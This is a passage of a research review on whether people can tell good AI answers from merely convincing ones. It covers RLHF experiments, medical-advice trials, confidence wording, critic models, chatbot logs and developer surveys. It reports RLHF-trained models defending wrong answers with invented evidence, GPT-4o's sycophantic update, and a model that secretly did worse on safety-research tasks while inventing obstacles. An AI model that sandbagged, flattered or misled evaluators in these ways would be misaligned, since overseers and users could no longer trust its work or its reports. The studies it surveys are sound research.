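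Experiments with simulated users can't show how much annoyance people would accept for a better answer, because simulated users don't get tired of questions or leave. In most of these experiments they also knew exactly what they wanted from the start, whereas a real tenant may not realize that a $2,800 fee matters to her until she sees it. The researchers who ran the 2025 experiment call their simulation idealized because the simulated user eventually gave all the necessary information in every conversation, and they think real losses are probably larger. But they acknowledge that splitting a request as finely as possible can seem unrealistic and adversarial, which could make the measured loss larger than in ordinary use.

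## Studies of whether people can tell good answers from convincing ones

Most ways of customizing a model depend on someone recognizing which answer meets the user's requirements. Raters choose between answers during RLHF, and the tenant decides whether to trust her summary. If people approve answers that only look right, training will make the model produce more of them, and users will act on them.

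### Training a model on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model better at a task or only better at winning approval. They distinguished whether an answer is correct from the rating a person gives it in limited time and from the score used in training. The training score usually comes from a reward model and can reflect people's weaknesses, such as trusting any answer that quotes statistics.

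The experiment used two models with about seven billion weights each, which was small even in 2024. One answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs, each of which counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests, an average of 34.

For the reading task, the researchers ran RLHF with two reward models, one fitted to people's judgments of arguments on this task and the other to choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. They had too few human ratings of programs to fit a reward model, so they watched how people checked code. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with human ratings at 0.59, almost as strongly as one person's ratings correlated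 with another's (0.63).

Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged the reading answers. They had the passage and three minutes for each answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to run their own tests. None of the evaluators knew whether an answer came from before or after RLHF, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

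| Task and training score | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved | Mistaken verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. The third column counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it failed. Evaluators didn't put in less effort either, since they used the full three minutes on the reading answers and spent slightly longer on programs written after training.

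### What made the wrong answers convincing

Before RLHF, the reading model often made mistakes that were easy to spot, such as starting to defend one option and ending up defending the other. Afterwards, it argued consistently for its choice, and its invented evidence was more convincing. On a question about the effect of redirecting money to open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong option with a made-up quotation, according to which open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy. An evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as a reason.

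The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer small, separate functions. Evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the worse program looked better to the evaluator. The trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set, while the untrained model's program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3 percent of the full set.

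Wen and colleagues also trained the models with true correctness as the reward and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and approval of wrong answers increased much less than it had after training on the original scores. This suggests that most of the effect came from the flawed scores rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### Missing information in the experiment

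Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading experiment had withheld essential information from the models. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could score only how convincing an argument sounded. The model in training received at most 482 tokens of the passage, and a check using GPT-4o found that more than 85 percent of the questions could not be answered from that much text. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to argue convincingly. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

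They then corrected the experiment that used the general reward model by switching to a newer Llama model, letting it reason before answering, and giving both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, but had stayed near 50 in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the text.

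Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information on purpose, because real raters can't check long documents either, although they don't mention this in their paper. The programming experiment had a milder form of the same issue. It cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, a limit that may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat that experiment or any of the human evaluations.

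Their critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. But the evaluators, who had the whole passage, did approve up to 70 percent of the wrong answers from a model that had been trained to argue without it. A developer would create similar training conditions by asking raters to rank lease summaries without opening the lease.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in another RLHF experiment. After training, more than 80 percent of answers received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48 percent. On one benchmark, the answers also contained more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and *paltering*, which means misleading someone with literally true statements. Evaluators evidently didn't penalize this language enough to lower their ratings, but the ratings don't show whether they believed it.

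### Medical advice in the hands of the public

Evaluators in these experiments only judged finished answers, while ordinary users also have to describe the problem and decide what to do with the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested all three tasks in a randomized trial with 1,298 people in the UK.

Each participant read one or two of ten everyday medical scenarios, written in the second person with some irrelevant details about lifestyle and history. They had to choose a kind of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had agreed on the right kind of care, and four others had supplied the relevant conditions. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use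 at home. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, such as the National Health Service's.

The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's replies to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
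| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants who used the models. The models alone identified the right kind of care 56.3 percent of the time on average. Participants who used them did so less than 44.2 percent of the time, about the same as the control group.

Some of the loss occurred because participants left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

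More of the loss came after the model had given a relevant suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 percent were relevant, so they did little better than picking at random from the model's suggestions. Because the scoring accepted any list with at least one relevant condition, a participant who copied down every condition the model mentioned would have been right about two thirds of the time.

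The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. Most experiments on clarifying questions use simulated users of this kind, so they may overestimate how much real users would benefit.

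The participants weren't ill, and worry might make a real patient more or less careful. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions or make the most important suggestion clearer. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but don't know whether people using them would do better. In their results, models sometimes scored above 80 percent on a benchmark while the people using them scored below 20 percent.

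### How much expertise helps

People with medical training may get more from a chatbot. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial with 68 students. Students with access to a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5 percent of cases, compared with 32.4 percent without it. In a case of a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3 percent of students with the model got the diagnosis right, and none of the others did.

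Medical students know which symptoms to report and can judge whether a suggested disease fits them. But the cases differed from those in the British trial, which used common conditions that people could look up for themselves. A model can add more when few people would think of the disease, so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

Expertise doesn't guarantee a benefit either. In a debugging experiment reported in *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), programmers without AI help solved more tasks correctly and fewer incorrectly than those with it. The paper cautions that these totals don't show the help did harm, since the help seemed somewhat useful on easier tasks. It also conjectures that programmers who know a language well have learned to spot bad suggestions.

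### Length and stated confidence

People who can't check an answer have to judge it by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. Participants saw the question, the answer and usually an explanation, but not the probability the model assigned to the answer.

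The researchers measured how well these estimates separated correct answers from wrong ones by

AUC = P(confidence in a random correct answer > confidence in a random wrong answer)

with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Source of the confidence | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own probabilities | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
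| People who read its usual explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but most of it didn't reach readers. People also overestimated how often the models were right, partly because of the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50 to 63 percent right, and participants accustomed to more reliable chatbots would guess too high.

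In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. People trusted answers that began "I am sure" most, followed by "I am somewhat sure" and then "I am not sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of confidence. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements.

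Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's probability for its answer, such as "I am not sure" for a low-probability answer. People's confidence was then closer to the model's true accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers didn't improve. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the model on the same questions.

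These participants could do little with a warning because they mostly lacked the knowledge to find a better answer. A tenant who reads "I'm not sure about the pet clause" can check the lease, so honest wording could help her more than it helped the participants.

Very short answers may also be hard to judge. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 24 professionals 15 pieces of reasoning by GPT-5, including seven in which the researchers had planted a wrong conclusion. By the study's estimates, people caught the error 25 percent of the time in short answers, 54 percent in medium ones and 31 percent in long ones. But each length had only two or three wrong answers, so the differences may reflect how easy those particular errors were to spot. The estimates are also imprecise, with a range of 36 to 71 percent for medium answers.

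Ten experts helped develop and test *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a classification of mistakes in answers about research papers. Some wrong answers included background or speculation that obscured the main error and made it harder to verify, which suggests that extra length can do harm. Readers might learn to watch for such material. Staddon and Oprea (2025), in *Better LLM Alignment by Empowering Humans to Safely Interact with LLMs*, cite earlier work in which GPT-4's answers to security questions were more often flawed if they didn't address the question at the start. They caution that the dataset was small and specialized.

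### Critiques written by models

Another remedy is to have a model look for the errors. In 2024, OpenAI tested this on code with CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Training a critic with human ratings raises the original problem again, because a rater who can't find a bug can't tell whether the critic has missed it. OpenAI got around this by planting most of the bugs:

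1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. They tried to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts.
2. They compared several critiques of the altered code, knowing where the bugs were.
3. OpenAI trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to train the critic by reinforcement learning.
4. For each new piece of code, the critic wrote 28 critiques, and software chose the one with the highest value of

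reward + λ × number of passages criticized

Suppose one critique has three comments and a reward of 2.0, and another has six comments and a reward of 1.4. With λ at 0.1, the shorter critique scores higher, 2.3 to 2.0. With λ at 0.3, the longer one scores higher, 3.2 to 2.9. Critiques selected with a higher λ catch more real bugs but also include more invented ones and trivial complaints.

CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Ordinary ChatGPT also caught more than the contractors. Both models invented bugs much more often than people did. Contractors who edited a critique from CriticGPT found about as many problems as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer.

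McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor read the critique and substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24 percent of cases. Without a critique, second contractors did so in only 6 percent of cases. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. Some contractors may also have accepted false criticisms. The project aimed to produce better models by training them on ratings made with the critic's help, but the researchers didn't test whether this worked.

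Newer models miss few bugs in some tests, but false alarms remain a problem. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test in which twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and faulty chip designs. All but one missed at most 3.5 percent of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2 and 59 percent of the correct ones. If 10 of 100 designs were faulty, the model with the highest false alarm rate would wrongly reject about 53 correct designs, and the model with the lowest would wrongly reject about two. An engineer using the first model would have to work out which of its roughly 63 warnings were real.

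### Trusting the helper too much

A model's help can also mislead people. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of help for people checking whether sentences were factually correct. Raters who saw a model's verdict with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the model had misjudged. Adding the model's stated confidence didn't prevent this. Showing only search results, or a debate between two sides, didn't improve accuracy when the model was right or reduce it when the model was wrong, perhaps because raters ignored this help.

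The help that influenced people therefore also led them to repeat the model's mistakes. Whether it improves judgment overall depends on how often the model is right and how often people would have been right without it. Suppose raters are right 70 percent of the time on their own, and with help they correctly judge 85 percent of the sentences the model gets right and 40 percent of those it gets wrong. Help then raises their accuracy to 80.5 percent if the model is right 90 percent of the time, but lowers it to 67 percent if the model is right 60 percent of the time.

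*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who receive an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the model, which would make the human check pointless. It also describes having people and models rate answers separately, then combining their ratings. Raters who haven't seen the model's reasoning can't be swayed by it, but the combined rating will still be wrong when the person and the model make the same mistake.

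## Evidence from systems in use

Researchers wrote most of the requests in the experiments and benchmarks described so far. Records of ordinary use contain real requests, but researchers have to infer the answer each user wanted from what that user did or wrote next.

### What people write after an answer

Many studies of chat logs use WildChat, which *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) describes as the largest public collection of natural chatbot conversations. WildChat's creators gave people free access to ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024, and in return published about a million of their conversations without their names. The collection probably includes few conversations from people who would hesitate to share a lease or a medical complaint, and it includes none with current models.

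*WildReward* (2026) reports that in a sample of 10,000 WildChat exchanges, about 82 percent of users' next messages expressed no opinion of the answer, 17 percent contained negative feedback, such as pointing out an error, and 1 percent were positive. Some complaints were unjustified, as when a user objected to a refusal that the researchers considered correct.

Counting whole conversations gives a similar result. *WildFeedback* (2024) reports that about 12.8 percent of WildChat's 148,715 multi-turn conversations contain a sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, such as "thank you" or "revise it". GPT-4 labeled the conversations, and its agreement with human experts, corrected for chance, was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction. Agreement between people was similar, which means that even careful readers often disagree about whether a message is a complaint.

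*How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, used software to classify users' apparent reactions in real ChatGPT conversations as good, bad or unknown, based on their next messages. Good reactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. In the *WildReward* sample, by contrast, bad reactions outnumbered good ones by 17 to 1.

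Better models and different users may explain some of this contrast. The definition of a good reaction probably matters too, since a classifier that counts only explicit thanks will find far fewer good reactions than one that also counts a cheerful follow-up question. The ChatGPT study covered consumer accounts, so it excluded people using a company's subscription. Both measures also miss anyone who left after reading one answer.

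Even a clear complaint can be hard to use. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) used a reward model to compare chatbots' original and revised answers in WildChat conversations where users had given negative feedback. The model scored the revised answer higher 74 percent of the time when its input included the feedback, but only 29 percent of the time when it didn't. The complaints apparently contained requirements that the original requests had left out, although a reply to a complaint can also read strangely without the complaint.

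The researchers then had a stronger model answer the same requests, with and without the user's feedback. The answers written with feedback beat those written without it only 44 percent of the time, even when the judge could see the feedback. For these requests, the stronger model did at least as well without the feedback.

### Failures without a complaint

Potts and Sudhof looked for failures that users never mentioned. They took 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, leaving out explicit content, attempts to get around the chatbot's rules and requests it refused at once. They then labeled the conversations in two stages:

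1. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked each conversation, message by message, for 63 signals, such as the user expressing frustration or the chatbot acknowledging a correction.
2. Opus 4.6 read a short report of those signals, without the conversation itself, and judged whether something had gone wrong and whether the user had shown it.

Opus found a failure in 63 percent of the conversations. In 79 percent of those failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The user gave a clear sign in 12 percent, and the evidence was mixed in the other 9 percent.

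In the most common pattern, the user left abruptly. In another, the chatbot gave a plausible answer that served a different goal from the user's, and neither the user nor the chatbot detected the mismatch. The tenant, for example, might receive an essay on lease law instead of a summary. In a third common pattern, the chatbot confidently gave a wrong answer and the user accepted it.

The 79 percent figure overstates how often users keep quiet about failures. In 63 percent of the conversations (coincidentally also the failure rate), the user sent only one message, so the log couldn't include a complaint about the reply. In longer conversations, 50 percent of failures were invisible. Leaving is also ambiguous, because satisfied users close the chat too.

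The failure labels may also be unreliable. Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94 percent of them when they read only the signal reports, and on 86 percent when they read the conversations. Potts and Sudhof chose the first method for its higher agreement, but two models that read the same short report have less to disagree about. Neither figure measures how often users would have called an answer a failure.

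To estimate how newer models would do, the researchers gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to four models from 2025 and 2026. The failure rate was 41.7 percent for the original answers and under 10 percent for the newer models. Most failures remained invisible, but this was almost unavoidable because no user saw the new answers. Opus 4.6 graded its own answers and those of similar models, so it may have missed mistakes it would make itself.

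The individual signals are more informative about what has changed. The table compares the original answers with those of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Signal | Original answers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered without a clarifying question | 39.5% | 21.7% |
| Made an assumption without stating it | 15.8% | 10.0% |
| Drifted off the topic | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Gave more than the user asked for | 17.2% | 27.9% |

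Drifting off topic, a failure users can easily see, disappeared from the sample, while unstated assumptions fell by only about a third. Sonnet's failure rate was under 10 percent, but it skipped clarifying questions more than twice as often as it failed. Many of its guesses must therefore have been good enough for the annotator, which didn't know the users' purposes either.

Users object more in some fields than in others. Among the ten most common domains, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, and unnoticed mismatches of purpose with creative writing. Potts and Sudhof suggest that programmers can check an answer and are inclined to argue with it. A company that ranked problems by the number of complaints would therefore tend to neglect problems with writing in favor of those with code.

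### What developers report

Surveys can reach people after they have tried to use an answer. In its *Developer Survey 2025*, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, asked which problems or frustrations people had encountered with AI tools and let them select all that applied. Of 31,476 respondents, 66 percent chose "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite" and 45 percent chose the extra time needed to debug AI-generated code. Four percent reported no problems.

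The question was whether people had encountered such answers, not how often, so someone who saw one near miss in a year counts the same as someone who sees ten a day. The total also includes the 23.5 percent who selected "I don't use AI tools regularly". Depending on how many of them also selected "almost right", the share of other respondents who selected it could be anywhere from 56 to 86 percent.

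Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Of those who responded, 14,304 answered a question about how much they trusted the output of AI tools or agents in their work.

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
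| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI tools | 0.5% |

The increase in trust that Stack Overflow calls huge, from 31 percent in 2025 to 87 percent in 2026, may partly reflect a change in the answer options. The 2025 survey offered a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust", while the 2026 figure adds up the four answers that begin "I trust it". A developer who checks everything might have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing their mind. The 2026 answers are more useful for showing what trust depends on, which for nearly half the respondents was being able to check the output.

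Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that people who develop with AI mostly use it to generate code in areas they know (67 percent) and to debug (61 percent). Only 20 percent use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems, where mistakes can reach customers.

The respondents aren't a random sample. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, which favors people who use the site often. In the 2026 survey, 64 percent said they now visit the site less for simple questions. Developers who have stopped visiting because AI satisfies their needs are the least likely to respond. Stack Overflow also sells its archive to AI companies as verified technical knowledge, so it benefits from findings that AI answers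 need trustworthy sources.

In a survey by Atlassian, which sells software for managing development work, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68 to 26 percent in a year (InfoQ, *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell*, 2026). Engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. The decline doesn't show that the tools got worse, because people have to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI, and that gets harder the longer they use it.

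### When someone else receives the answer

The person who writes a prompt isn't always the one who needs the result. In September 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab gave the name *workslop* to AI-generated work that "masquerades as good work" but lacks the substance to move a task forward (quoted in MacLellan, 2025). An employee might ask a chatbot for a client report, like how it looks and send it on. The exchange would look successful in the chat log, even if a colleague later discovered that the report contained no recommendation.

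BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* reports that 40 percent of 1,150 full-time US desk workers surveyed online had received workslop in the previous month. Respondents estimated that 15.4 percent of the work content they received was workslop, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*. About 40 percent of the workslop came from peers, and 18 percent went from staff to their managers. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports that 53 percent of employees admit to sending it at least some of the time.

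Recipients had to guess whether AI was involved, so the survey missed AI-written work that was good enough to escape notice and may have counted bad work that a person wrote unaided. It also missed polished documents whose errors the recipient never found. The category's vivid name and definition may have encouraged people to include ordinary annoyances.

BetterUp's estimate of the cost deserves more doubt. It puts the loss at $186 a month for each affected employee, based on nearly two hours to deal with each incident. For a company of 10,000 people, 40 percent of them affected, that comes to about $9 million a year:

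10,000 × 0.40 × $186 × 12 = $8.9 million

But AB magazine's *Stop the workslop* quotes one of the researchers as saying that the two hours are only about 20 minutes more than recipients would have spent if the sender hadn't used AI. If the $186 covers the whole two hours, as it appears to, using AI added about a sixth of the published cost, or $1.5 million. That figure doesn't subtract the value of any time the sender saved. BetterUp sells coaching to employers, so it benefits from a large estimate of a problem that better management might solve.

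### Real work graded by hand

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, avoided much of this guesswork by giving models tasks from its own work, so its staff knew what they wanted and could judge whether they got it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

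Partial scores were much higher. Graded by hand against that standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent. These scores are compatible with the lower result because a report can do most of what an employer wants and still need rework. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center.

A program cannot check for the typical faults. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference is a problem for anyone who asks a model to review its own draft or uses an LLM judge to compare work by models and people.

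The 17-point gap between the two leading models was hard to predict from benchmarks, because the models roughly tie on Epoch's own index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Lee reports index scores for earlier versions in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, with 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics and trailed in software engineering, so models with similar totals can have different strengths.

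A benchmark built from professional tasks reversed the order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in fields such as law, finance and chip design, despite weak results in software engineering. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, chose fields where it expects the most advanced models to matter most, and wrote the tasks with 14 outside companies. Epoch's study covers the needs of one research organization. Each ranking could be right for its own tasks, but a tenants' advice service couldn't use either to determine which model writes better lease summaries.

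Part of the gap between the models and Epoch's staff may come from unwritten standards. Employees learn over months what their editor considers an important finding. For a model that starts each task without that experience, the request is underspecified even when the instructions look complete.

### Three failures that went unnoticed at first

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, and it acknowledged that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

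OpenAI had evidence of the problem before the release. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, a small user trial suggested that people liked the new version, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

This is the clearest case of a widely used product in which user approval helped to produce worse answers. However, the explanation is OpenAI's own, and the company changed several things at once without publishing a test of each. Thumbs ratings also come only from people who choose to click, soon after reading an answer. A tenant who learns in April that the chatbot flattered her in January is unlikely to change her rating.

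OpenAI described a different failure in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. They then gave it matched coding tasks, described as either safety research or research to make models more capable. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the safety version and about 16 percent in the capability version, without disclosing that it was doing worse work. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

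Because the tasks matched, lack of ability doesn't explain the difference, so this case fits the Codex researchers' definition of misalignment better than most bad answers do. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work and grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Some tasks involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these. After a refusal, the researchers would at least have known to look for help elsewhere, whereas after a poor result they could have concluded that their idea didn't work.

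OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the behavior. Staff who knew the work noticed it, but only the comparison between matched tasks showed how large the effect was. An ordinary customer has no matched request to compare, so they would blame the 6-point gap on a hard problem or a mediocre model. The result concerns one model and an unusual kind of work, and doesn't suggest that chatbots hold back on everyday tasks such as summarizing a lease.

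A model can also fail someone by doing exactly what they asked. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling an AI research tool to return only peer-reviewed work. The rule stayed in the tool's memory file while much of the most useful work on AI and education began to appear as preprints and company white papers, so the tool left these out for months. Colleagues kept emailing papers it should have found, and Illingworth took this as a sign of being well connected before thinking to read the file.

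The tool followed its instruction every time, so no error message could have revealed the problem, and a benchmark would have given it full marks for constraint satisfaction. The account is a single anecdote from a newsletter that sells advice on using AI, and it doesn't establish how common forgotten rules are. It does show how a forgotten rule can remain in effect unnoticed, because the user saw only the papers that passed the filter, and each of those was a reasonable result.

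### Where use and tests disagree

Failure rates are much higher on benchmarks than in user logs. The 14 models in *COMPLEXIF* passed only a quarter of its program-checked tasks on average, while newer models failed on fewer than 10 percent of the WildChat requests. This is largely because benchmark designers look for conditions that models often fail to meet. But the WildChat figure probably understates how often responses missed what users wanted, because the annotators saw only what users had typed.

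Users also avoid some failures by choosing which tasks to give a model. A developer can use AI for familiar code and keep it away from live systems, whereas a benchmark gives every model every task. This helps explain how 62 percent of developers in the 2026 survey could view AI favorably a year after 66 percent reported answers that were almost right. High satisfaction may reflect good judgment about when to use a model as much as the quality of its answers.

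The field evidence and the experiments agree most closely on which failures go unnoticed. In the prompting experiments, agents that broke unstated rules still finished the job, and reports on vaguer questions still had sound citations. The silent mismatches in WildChat and the missing papers in Illingworth's searches were similarly easy to overlook. The GPT-4o update resembles the experiments in which training on approval made wrong answers more convincing, although its users were rating replies to their own questions, while participants in the experiments were paid to judge arguments.

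OpenAI's account also fits the mixed results on memory and sycophancy. The company had seen memory make the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Index scores and users' judgments differ most for the best models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on a combined index, but people who had to use the results found one much better than the other and neither good enough. Many benchmarks reward a correct final answer, which a model can reach without deciding which of its findings matter to the reader. Epoch's staff needed the model to make that decision, and so does a tenant who wants an eleven-page lease summarized in 150 words.
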